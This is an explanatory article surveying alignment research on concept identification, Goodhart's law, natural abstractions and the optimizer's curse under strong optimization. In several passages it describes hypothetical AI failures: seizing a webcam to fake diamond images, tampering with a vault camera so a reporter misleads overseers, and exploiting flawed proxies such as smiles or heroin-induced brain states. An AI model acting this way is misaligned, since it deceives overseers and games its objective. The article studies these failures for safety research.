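# Whether a correctly identified concept stays correct under strong optimization against it

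## What it means to identify a concept and then optimize against it

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what people intend. Those intentions have proved very hard to write down, so some researchers hope to use a concept the AI has already learned instead. An AI that learns from enough data about the world will probably form its own concepts, and one of them may match the human concept of a good outcome. Engineers could then locate that concept inside the system and make it the goal.

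An AI that has a concept as its goal searches through possible plans and carries out whichever one the concept scores highest. Suppose the concept agrees with human judgment on nearly everything but gives a very high score to a few terrible outcomes. A weak search will probably never find those outcomes, but a strong one will, because it looks for the highest scores. So one might require a concept both to be the right one and to stay right when a powerful optimizer searches for its highest values. Researchers disagree about whether the second requirement adds anything to the first, partly because they mean different things by "the right one".

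### An AI that makes diamonds

A concept, in this literature, is an idea in the mind of a person or a machine that captures some structure in the world. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) gives the example of someone with a working concept of a tree, who can recognize new trees and predict things about them without having memorized a list of trees. A learned concept is a quantity inside a trained model that serves the same purpose. For trees, it is high when a tree is present and low when there is none. The intended concept is what people mean by the word, and it is the standard for judging the learned one.

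There is decent evidence that neural networks form such quantities. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) cites work going back to 2013 in which researchers found human concepts as directions in the space of a model's internal activity. *Natural Latents* (2025) adds that engineers can graft parts of one network onto another, which would be surprising if each network represented the world in its own way. But the same paper starts from the problem that two models can make identical predictions about everything observable and still have completely different internal structures. Researchers have so far observed networks converging on similar structures, but nothing yet guarantees that they will.

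"Good outcome" is an awkward example to reason with, because people disagree about what it covers. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) proposed the cleaner problem of specifying an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. The amount of diamond seems to have an exact definition: the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Using this definition doesn't require settling any ethical questions.

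Even this is hard, because an AI's input is something like a stream of pixels from a webcam, not carbon atoms. The AI builds a model of the world that predicts the pixels. If the designers make pictures of diamonds the goal, the AI can do very well by seizing control of the webcam and showing it pictures of diamonds. If they want real diamonds, they have to find the diamonds in the AI's model, which may be an enormous program in a format that nobody can read. Finding what in an AI's model corresponds to a human concept is called ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as real. The tutorial *Ontology identification* stresses that the model will probably keep changing after the designers have finished, in ways they did not foresee.

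A thought experiment in *Ontology identification* shows how that can go wrong. The programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They can read the AI's model, in which every carbon atom is a basic object of "type 6" with a list of its neighbors, and they set the goal as the number of type-6 objects with exactly four type-6 neighbors. Then the AI gathers data from the real universe, which has no indivisible atoms. A person would easily reinterpret "carbon" as any nucleus with six protons. But for an agent that can only consider hypotheses about indivisible atoms, the simplest explanation is that a gigantic computer, built of such atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its webcam. It then tries to make diamonds in the world outside that computer, and nothing in our world counts toward its goal. The tutorial gives no formula for the reinterpretation a person would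 make, and it predicts that real systems will meet the problem early, as soon as they find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) makes a related point about human values in general. People care about other people, trees and cars, which are all latent variables, meaning things that a mind infers from its sense data. They care about the true state of these things, not just their own estimate of it. Wentworth imagines an AI that learns human preferences by showing people pictures from possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In some of those worlds, a genocide is under way in a country that the pictures barely cover. People rank these worlds low only when the mass graves make the news, so the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

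A person has a utility function u(X) over latent variables X and acts to maximize its expected value E[u(X)], but may never find out u(X). To help, an AI must know what X corresponds to in the world or in its own model, and working this out is called the pointers problem. Sometimes X corresponds to nothing, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. The concepts of trees and diamonds do correspond to patterns in the world, and noticing those patterns helps anyone make predictions.

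Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates several difficulties that people had grouped under Wentworth's title and argues that Goodhart's law underlies them all. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimizes it. Demski takes this to imply that "an approximate value function is almost never good enough", which is why the pointer has to be accurate. As of August 2026, *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes* (2026) still listed value learning, including the pointers problem, as open.

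### Three meanings of "correctly identified"

In the weakest sense, a concept has been identified when the learned concept agrees with human judgments on the cases that people normally meet or have checked. Testing can establish this, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows that it leaves open what the system has learned. In the paper's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a component called the reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would give the right answer in all of these cases. The "direct translator" looks up the diamond in the AI's model of the vault and translates what it finds into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers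 differ when the diamond is gone but a robber, or a plan of the AI's own, has tampered with the camera so well that no viewer could tell. The human simulator then reports that the diamond is still there.

In a stronger sense, identifying a concept means that the learned concept refers to the same variable people are talking about, so "diamond" picks out diamonds and not things that look like diamonds or that people mistake for them. The direct translator meets this standard, and a solution to the pointers problem would too.

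The strongest standard for identifying a concept is full agreement, which means giving the same verdict on every possible case, including cases no human has imagined. This requires more than shared reference. *Ontology identification* gives the example of carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds. Most people who use the word "diamond" have never decided whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as one. The tutorial compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, where many considerations bear on the answer and the facts about chimpanzee brains do not settle it. An AI could mean the same thing by "diamond" as people do, decide the borderline cases for itself, and then produce borderline cases in bulk because they are easy to make. Full agreement may also be an incoherent standard, since it assumes that the human concept already settles every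 case.

Whether correct identification is enough depends on which meaning is used. Ordinary agreement is not enough, as the human simulator shows. Full agreement leaves no errors in the concept for a search to find, so it is enough as far as the concept goes, almost by definition. The unresolved dispute is about shared reference, and whether a concept that refers to the right thing can still contain errors in strange cases that a strong search would reach.

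### Wrong concepts and wrong estimates

Even with full agreement, the AI can still fail in one way, by wrongly predicting what its actions will produce. For example, an AI with a perfect concept of diamond might expect a certain furnace to produce diamond when it actually produces graphite.

Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* distinguishes two kinds of error. It uses V for what people truly value, T for the formal target they give the AI, and U for the AI's current estimate of T. A gap between U and T is an estimation error, while a gap between T and V is an error in the concept itself.

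Searching makes both kinds worse. The option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, even if each estimate taken alone is unbiased. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. In Yudkowsky's example, five actions are each worth $10, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth minus $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The action with the highest estimate will be one of the bad five about 90% of the time.

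The two errors differ in whether learning corrects them. As the AI learns more, U moves toward T. The AI can also distrust estimates that look too good, although how well this works depends on its assumptions about its own errors. Nothing similar moves T toward V. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose designers define human values by some property of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats a shout of "stop!" as evidence about its target. Later it scans a brain in full detail and becomes certain that the target, as defined, is highest when humans are on heroin. The shouting is then no longer evidence about the target. The AI's estimate is now perfect, but the outcome is worse because its earlier uncertainty had been hiding the flaw in the definition.

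In a real network, it can be hard to tell a bad concept from a good concept working from poor evidence. Either could explain why the "diamond" quantity responds to a convincing piece of glass. One way to tell them apart, at least in principle, is to ask whether the quantity would stay high if the AI knew everything about the glass. If it would, the concept is at fault.

### How hard a search pushes

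Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for high scores. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-n selection, which draws n candidates from a starting policy (the rule that normally produces plans or outputs), scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. With n = 1, there is no pressure.

To compare this with other methods, researchers measure how far the selected outputs have moved from the starting policy. The usual yardstick is KL divergence, which is the average, over outputs of the new policy, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. For best-of-n the standard formula is

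KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, we replace each candidate's score with its rank u, the share of ordinary candidates that score below it. Ordinary candidates have ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n has a rank at or below u only if all n candidates do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. For n = 1,000 it comes to about 5.9 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

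The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers had treated it as exact. With two equally likely outputs, for instance, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close when the same output is unlikely to appear twice in the sample. If no single output has a probability above one in a billion, the formula is off by at most 0.002 nats at n = 1,000. Detailed plans are probably varied enough to meet this condition.

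Suppose a diamond-making AI uses its concept of diamond to score plans, and it judges 9,999 plans in 10,000 correctly. The remaining plan produces no diamond, perhaps because it fills a warehouse with some material that the AI mistakes for diamond, but it scores higher than every good plan. If the AI picks the highest-scoring of n random plans, it will pick a bad one whenever the sample contains at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

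| Plans searched (n) | KL divergence, at most | Chance that the search picks a bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 0.01% |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 nats | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10.5 nats | 99.995% |

The concept is the same in every row. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the flaw, because an inspector who checked 1,000 random plans would find nothing wrong about 90% of the time.

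The example depends heavily on how the misjudged plans score. If the concept misjudged one plan in 10,000 but gave those plans scores no different from other plans' scores, the search would pick a bad plan 0.01% of the time, however long it ran. If it scored some good plans too low, the search would pass over them and lose very little. Only errors that put bad plans at the top do this kind of damage, and an accuracy figure doesn't measure how many of the errors are of that kind.

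*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar toy case with three possible outputs, whose ordinary probabilities are 49%, 49% and 2%. The score correlates positively with true quality, but the rare output scores highest by exploiting a spurious part of the score. Best-of-100 selection would choose it about 87% of the time. Real models can behave this way too. In one experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), true quality peaked near n = 512 and had collapsed by n = 2,048.

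### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a proxy, the score that someone optimizes, diverges from the goal.

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. The diamond prospector who digs at the site with the best test result will usually find less than the test suggested.
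- Extremal: very high values of the proxy occur in circumstances unlike those in which people observed it tracking the goal. A formula that fits the observed range may leave out terms that matter beyond it, or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low above its design limit.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but acting on the proxy does not move the goal. Diamond mines have fences around them, and building more fences yields no diamonds.
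- Adversarial: another agent with its own aims exploits the proxy, like a supplier who earns a fee per certified diamond and forges the certificates.

Regressional and extremal Goodhart matter most here because searching over plans with an imperfect score is enough to produce them, without any intervention in the world or any opponent. Causal and adversarial Goodhart still apply to an AI that acts, and tampering with a camera is a fair example of the causal kind, but they involve problems beyond the quality of the concept.

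Of the two, the extremal kind is usually more dangerous. With bell-shaped noise, the regressional kind mostly means that the chosen plan is less good than its score. If the noise varies as much as the goal does, a plan that scores four units above average will on average be two units better than average, and the top-scoring plan is still the best bet. This can fail when errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes conditions under which more selection then does harm. In the extremal kind, the top-scoring plan can be worthless, as it was in the table, where the concept tracked diamonds almost everywhere and failed only for the highest-scoring plans, which were the ones the search was looking for.

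### Four positions

People who accept most of the above still draw different conclusions about what an AI's designers need to achieve.

- Exact identification is enough: if the AI's goal really is the variable that people mean, a stronger search only produces more of what they want.
- Robustness is a separate and harder requirement: a concept can pass every available test and still contain errors, and, as *Goodhart's Curse* argues, a powerful optimizer will tend to seek them out.
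- The AI need not search for flaws in its own concept at all: Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, describes how training might produce an agent that steers toward typical diamonds without anyone ever fixing an exact definition.
- Designers should limit how hard the AI optimizes, for example with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one.

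## The case that exact identification is enough

If an AI's target T equals what people truly value, V, for every possible outcome, a stronger search can only help. So if a search on T turns up something terrible, T did not equal V for every outcome. On this view, a correct concept needs no separate property of robustness.

The claim that an exactly identified concept stays correct under strong optimization is hard to fault logically, but it is nearly empty, because its defenders can explain any failure by saying the concept must have been slightly wrong. The position becomes interesting when they also claim that exact formulations exist for the things that matter in alignment, and that people can recognize one before applying a powerful optimizer to it. John Wentworth has done the most to develop both of these further claims.

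### True Names

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), Wentworth uses "True Name" for a mathematical formulation of a concept that keeps working as intended even when someone optimizes hard for it. He starts with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded it for the number of nails, it made tiny, useless ones, and when they switched to total weight, it made big lumps of steel. Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that every measure is an imperfect proxy and will eventually break. His counterexample comes from information theory.

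Suppose an engineer building secure equipment wants to be sure that nobody can learn the device's internal signals from the radio noise it gives off. Zero correlation between the two isn't enough, because an adversary could still recover something from more complicated statistics. For example, let the internal signal S be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal be R = S². Their correlation is zero, because when R is 1, S is equally likely to be −1 or 1. But anyone who sees R = 0 knows that S = 0.

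The measure the engineer needs is mutual information,

I(S; R) = Σ p(s, r) · log [ p(s, r) / (p(s) · p(r)) ],

which is zero only if S and R are statistically independent. In the small example R carries about 0.92 of the 1.58 bits in S. If the engineer gets this down to zero, the adversary's cleverness stops mattering. Processing R with any function g cannot create information about S, so I(S; g(R)) is zero too.

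Mutual information is defined without reference to adversaries or optimization. In a comment on the post, Scott Garrabrant, Manheim's coauthor on the variants of Goodhart's law, wrote that he thought robustness to optimization was a fairly direct consequence of having a True Name, but not what makes something a True Name, just as "robust to people trying to push it" is a poor definition of inertia. Wentworth agreed, adding that robustness might still be a sufficient condition.

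If correct identification were defined as robustness to optimization, the only way to check a formula for human values would be to optimize hard for it and see what happened, which people want to avoid. Other checks are possible if robustness is a consequence of correct identification. Wentworth suggests checking whether many instances of a concept yield the same formulation, then proving that the formulation has the other properties people expect. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, he compares this to Newton, who could tell he had the right concepts of force, mass and acceleration because they fit together in F = ma.

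People sometimes find robust solutions before they have a mathematical theory or proof. Competitive markets and reputation solved the nail problem long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets, and the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key only once, seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But people also got markets and encryption wrong repeatedly, and Wentworth expects an AI with a subtly wrong target to look fine at first.

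Some readers of the post objected to its central example because no physical device has exactly zero mutual information with its surroundings, and no finite set of measurements could confirm it if one did. Engineers work to a tolerance, for instance by adding enough lead shielding. An adversary may exploit whatever leaks through or find a channel the engineer forgot, such as vibration. Wentworth replied that small errors do little harm if they are small everywhere, and that the trouble comes from proxies that are close in familiar cases and far off in others. This reply replaces exactness with a tolerance, but the tolerance has to hold in every case the search can reach.

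A more serious worry is that most of what people care about may have no True Name. Mutual information captures an idea that was already close to mathematics, but it is much less clear what the True Name of a crab would be. In the interview, Wentworth separates concepts like force, which physicists can define cleanly, from concepts like "water bottle", which probably require a general theory of abstraction and a lot of data about our particular world. He writes of a True Name for human values only "insofar as such a thing exists", and suggests alternatives, such as a pointer we could use to generate the right formulation. Defenders answer that heat and motion also looked like a jumble of facts before anyone had a theory of them. This precedent is some encouragement for people who study agency or optimization in general, but weaker support for the hope that human values have a compact formula.

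### Natural abstractions

People might not need a formula for a messy concept if the structure of the world leads many different learners to it. Such a concept is called a natural abstraction, and learners converge on it because it summarizes the information that matters at a distance. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth splits the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims: many kinds of minds in our world converge on roughly the same abstractions, humans mostly use these same abstractions, and the abstractions mostly consist of information that is relevant far away.

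The exact positions of a tree's molecules make almost no predictable difference to anything on the other side of the forest, because the random motion of the air in between drowns out their effects. Only a little information about the tree gets through. Wentworth's telephone theorem applies to worlds like ours, where things directly affect only what is near them. In the limit of long distances, the only information that still matters is information that passes almost perfectly from each stage to the next. A predictor with limited memory has to discard most information, and it does best by keeping the information that reaches distant places. So predictors with very different designs should end up with similar summaries.

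Wentworth also points to how children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images, and a learner with no prior sense of what concepts look like would need about that many labeled examples to learn which ones show an apple. Babies need one or two, so they must already have a short list of candidate concepts. Natural abstractions would explain where that list comes from.

When asked whether a whale is a fish, Wentworth answers that words refer to clusters of similar things, and that a cluster can have a well-defined center and shape without a sharp boundary. Whales sit near the edge of the fish cluster and also belong to the mammal cluster. This account works well for communication and prediction, but it doesn't show that optimization would find its highest-scoring examples near the center of the cluster, where different minds agree most.

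### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth applied these ideas to human values. He begins with a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation contains all the information about their values, in the sense that it predicts everything they do, but nobody could use those values as a goal without knowing where in the simulation to find them. The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet in real neural networks trained only to predict, researchers find simple embeddings of trees, in which a single neuron, or one direction in the activity of a few neurons, tracks them.

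Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. He thinks "human" is one too, and that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He therefore gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

The AI must then use that embedding as its goal. Suppose engineers train the predictor further on human feedback, which is always a proxy because it includes people's mistakes. The system could learn to model the feedback process, mistakes and all, like the human simulator in the diamond vault. Or it could reuse its existing model of human values, which fits the feedback fairly well and is easier to learn. Wentworth hopes it will reuse the existing model. This requires feedback that is good enough to point toward human values but noisy enough that the system never learns how people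 produced it. He warned that no feedback may meet both conditions, and put the chance of success at 10–20% if the embedding exists.

Multiplying the two steps gives 7–14%. Wentworth put the chance of the whole path working at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. These are one researcher's guesses from 2020, but they show that most of the pessimism is about whether training will pick up the right concept. If it does, Wentworth calls the result a best case, in which the AI pursues a basically correct model of human values.

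Even so, he did not expect this best case to last. He wrote that alignment reached this way is unlikely to be highly reliable or robust to scale, and that nobody would know for sure whether it had worked. He wanted to use the first aligned AI, at roughly human level or a little above, to find better methods for aligning its successors. Alignment by default is therefore a weaker claim than the argument about T and V, because the concept only has to be good enough for an AI of roughly that level to do useful research and does not have to survive unlimited search.

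Wentworth has kept the natural-abstraction part of this picture. He now plans to look through an AI's concepts for a good target and then redirect the AI's search toward it. In the discussion of *The Plan 2025 Update*, one critic argued that concepts such as love, humor and probably consciousness depend on how a particular mind works, so they may be natural for humans but not for AIs. The critic added that how people would revise their values as they learned and reflected depends on the human mind too. An AI that reads enough human writing will surely learn to predict what people find funny, but it can do this well in every case people have written about and still extend the concept differently from people in new cases.

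### Whether networks converge

The 70% figure depends on different learners arriving at the same concepts, which researchers can partly test by comparing neural networks. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even between vision and language models, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. Wentworth and his coauthor David Lorell cited this work in 2025 as part of "ample empirical evidence" that concepts converge, but the evidence looks more mixed now.

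Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two flaws in the usual measurements of similarity between networks. Networks can look similar by chance when they have many dimensions relative to the number of test inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score well. To correct for both flaws, they shuffled the inputs so that the two networks' responses no longer matched up, recomputed the scores many times, and counted only the similarity beyond what shuffling produced. Most of the convergence then disappeared from global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of inputs. The networks still tended to agree on which inputs most resemble a given input, but not on the distances between them.

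*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), however, reports that among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained networks were more similar to one another than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on a standard global measure). Some of the similarity between models therefore comes from their shared architecture. The convergence was also concentrated in the stages that process the input, before the model reaches a decision, and was strongest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed.

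Other researchers remain confident in convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it "already overwhelming" but concedes there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that the loss of global convergence can come from how Gröger and colleagues calibrated a maximum over layers, so the question remains open. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence, if real, may only show that the networks share a statistical model of whatever generates their data.

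Agreement between networks about neighbors is weak evidence of exact identification. A certain crystal could be diamond's nearest neighbor in two networks but be much closer to it in one than in the other. A score built on one network could then rank unusual crystals very differently from a score built on the other. The similarity measures also average over a sample of inputs, so a few inputs on which the networks differ completely would hardly change the result.

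### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell wanted a guarantee of convergence as well as observations of it, and they proved one in *Natural Latents*. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Alice wants to be sure that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's happens to be. She can be sure exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

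- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is at least approximately a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. Either chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in the other.

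Bob's variable also mediates between X₁ and X₂, so any information they share must go through it. By redundancy, X₁ and X₂ both contain Λ, so Bob's variable must determine Λ. Alice needs redundancy because X₁ and X₂ each trivially mediate, so Bob could use either one as his variable. If Λ has to follow from whatever Bob picks, it has to follow from X₁ and from X₂ separately.

This is the closest thing to a theorem supporting the exact-identification view. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that simple conditions on one agent's model let us draw conclusions about the hidden variables in another's, so a person could learn something about an AI's concepts without first understanding its internals. But the result applies only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and a very capable AI will presumably predict many things better than people do. Natural latents also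 don't always exist, and Wentworth and Lorell write that the interesting ones are usually approximate.

### Guarantees that hold on average

In the theorem's approximate version, if Bob's variable satisfies mediation to within ε₁ and Alice's Λ satisfies redundancy to within ε₂, then Bob's variable determines Λ to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. These errors are KL divergences and conditional entropies, which are averages over the distribution the agents expect. An optimizer changes that distribution by selecting some outcomes over others.

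Wentworth and Lorell's example shows how much difference this can make. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always give the same answer. The average uncertainty about the first answer, given the second batch, is 0.058 bits, so the theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

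Almost all of that uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins, for which the uncertainty about the answer is close to 1 bit. If someone picks only coins with a bias between 0.49 and 0.51, the uncertainty is above 0.8 bits for every coin. Restricting the choice to this 2% of coins moves the distribution by log 50, or about 3.9 nats, which is less than the 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000 selection. The theorem is still true, but its bound applies only to coins drawn at random.

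Best-of-n selection can make an outcome at most n times as likely as before, since each of the n draws gives it one chance. An average error of ε can therefore grow to at most nε. If ε is 0.001 bits, this limit is 0.01 bits under best-of-10 selection. Under best-of-a-million, it is 1,000 bits, if individual errors can get that large.

An error of exactly zero is different, because n times zero is still zero. If Bob's variable determines Alice's in every case with nonzero probability, selecting among those cases can't produce an exception. The argument about T and V therefore holds for exact natural latents, as long as the search stays within outcomes that the original distribution allowed. It isn't guaranteed to hold for approximate ones, however small their average error. Similarly, a tiny positive mutual information could mean that the engineer's device leaks almost nothing all the time,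 or that it leaks everything on very rare occasions.

Wentworth and Lorell themselves found a more extreme case in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). A channel takes in a million random bits. If it works, the output equals the input, and the natural latent between them is the whole message. If it is broken, the output is unrelated to the input, and the natural latent is empty. One agent is almost certain that the channel works and another that it is broken, but each gives the opposite case a probability of about one in a quadrillion. For each agent, the corresponding latent meets both conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. Yet the two latents differ by a million bits, and about 50 bits of evidence would move one agent to the other's view.

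One can reply that a working channel and a broken one are different situations, so an agent's concepts should change when it learns whether the channel works. This seems right for an agent that only makes predictions. The change is a bigger problem for an agent whose goal depends on the latent, because a modest amount of evidence could leave its goal referring to nothing. The agent could also cause the change itself by breaking the channel.

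As a partial repair, Wentworth and Lorell construct the latent by randomly redrawing each variable given the others. In the channel example, the two agents' new latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the input and output. They later proved a bound of this kind for the general case, which they call mediocre because it gets worse as the number of variables grows.

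*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* deals more directly with changes in the distribution. It proves that if a latent is approximately natural over a mixture of several distributions, and remains so however the weights in the mixture change, then it is approximately natural over each of those distributions separately. An optimizer could not make such a latent stop being approximately natural just by shifting weight from common cases to rare ones. But applying the theorem requires showing that the latent is approximately natural under all weights, not only the original ones, and the theorem covers only the distributions in the mixture.

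## The case that robustness is a separate and harder requirement

Researchers who treat robustness as a separate requirement mostly accept that a perfectly identified concept would be safe to optimize. They doubt that anyone will ever have one. They expect engineers to end up with a concept that is right nearly everywhere, and they think a strong search could still turn it into a disaster. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

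1. Any concept that a system learns from data contains some errors.
2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.
3. A strong search selects plans with high scores, whether a score is high because the plan is good or because the concept is wrong about it.
4. So the chosen plan is more likely to be one that the concept misjudges than a random plan is.

Few people dispute that learned concepts contain errors. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* explains, a network may be too small to represent the right function, it learns from a finite sample, and engineers stop training before the best possible fit. Each of these limitations can only add to the network's average error, so the average is zero only if all three contributions are, which never happens in practice. But the average gives no information about where the errors are, and errors that only undervalue good plans do little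 harm.

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at each step, there are 10²⁰ plans of twenty steps. A concept that is wrong about only one plan in a trillion is still wrong about 100 million of these, and testers who checked a billion random plans would have about a 0.1% chance of finding even one.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3. The conclusion follows only if errors are more common among the highest scores than among ordinary ones, so it isn't enough that a search for high scores will find them. Even then, the conclusion is mild. If the concept is wrong about one plan in a trillion, a search could make errors a thousand times more likely and still almost never pick one. For the search to lead to disaster, some misjudged plans must score higher than the best good ones.

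### The optimizer's curse

The optimizer's curse is a simple version of this problem in which the errors are pure noise. Smith and Winkler named it in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and worked out how much disappointment people should expect when they always choose the option with the highest estimate.

Suppose a diamond maker has to choose between two furnaces, each of which will produce 10 carats. The diamond maker's estimate of each furnace's output is equally likely to be 8 or 12 carats, independently of the other, so neither estimate is biased. The diamond maker picks the furnace with the higher estimate, and three times out of four at least one estimate is 12. The estimate for the chosen furnace therefore averages 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 8 = 11 carats, one more than the furnace will produce.

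When options are equally good and their estimates have bell-shaped noise, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the noise if there are three options, and 1.54 if there are ten. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the chosen option's average overestimate is never negative, whatever the shape of the noise. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

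The curse weakens if the errors are shared. If both furnace estimates depend on the same faulty thermometer and always have the same error, choosing the higher one no longer favors overestimates. The curse also weakens as the options' true values get further apart relative to the noise. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the noise, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (originally reported as 0.22), and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time.

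The disappointment also grows slowly with the number of options. With normally distributed noise, it grows roughly as √(2 log n) for n options, and is about 3.2 standard deviations for a thousand equally good options and 4.9 for a million. The number of plans grows exponentially with their length, so the disappointment grows only with the square root of the length.

If the options are equally good, choosing an overestimated one leads to disappointment but no loss. Losses come when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between the rolls of two twenty-sided dice, and the highest of them reads 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

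Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what one expected beforehand. If the true values have mean m and variance τ², the noise has variance σ², and both are bell-shaped, then the corrected value of an estimate V is

m + (V − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The dice give a σ² of 66.5. Someone who expects a box to hold 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5, would correct the label of 60 to about 49 and rightly take the box with 50. But with a standard deviation of 10, they would correct it to 54 and take the wrong box. So the remedy depends on starting with good expectations, called a good prior, and Ben-Haim asks where anyone is supposed to get one.

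### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. An agent that optimizes a measure U in place of true values V will tend to seek out the places where U is too high, whether because an estimate is wrong or because the concept itself is wrong. Yudkowsky argues that a wide enough search will also find the flaws in the prior.

One of his examples is a rule that banks must hold reserves of 3%, by some exact definition. Accountants trying to get around the rule find ways to satisfy the definition, and the figure becomes a worse guide to whether a bank is stable. An AI that looks for very high values of U could have a similar problem without intending to get around anything, because those values are the most likely to be overestimates. The problem also arises if the AI improves a single plan in small steps instead of examining plans one by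 one. If each step goes in the direction that raises the score fastest, the AI will follow errors as readily as real improvements.

One defense is to have the AI avoid plans whose value it is unsure about, but this works only if the AI is unsure about the plans it misjudges. Yudkowsky worries that an AI cautious enough to guarantee this might never act, and that its programmers would then make exceptions for cases that seemed safe. A search could exploit mistakes in those exceptions.

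He also concedes that nobody has convincingly worked out when Goodhart's curse applies. For example, if U and V are positively correlated and jointly follow a bell curve, the problem is only regressional. The plan with the highest U is then overrated but probably still excellent.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with an AI that maximizes smiles as a stand-in for happiness. An AI that made people truly happy would also produce more smiles. But an AI that maximized smiles might cover the universe in molecule-sized smiley faces and produce no happiness at all. So the best plan by V scores fairly well on U, but a worthless plan scores vastly higher. Whether premise 3 leads to disaster depends on whether a worthless plan can also score vastly higher than the best plan on a learned concept.

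### Extreme solutions

Yudkowsky (2016) argues in *Edge instantiation* that the highest-scoring outcomes of most goals people might formalize or teach lie at some strange extreme. The smile example comes from a real proposal by Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, who suggested training AIs to recognize smiling people in pictures and giving them the goal of making humans smile.

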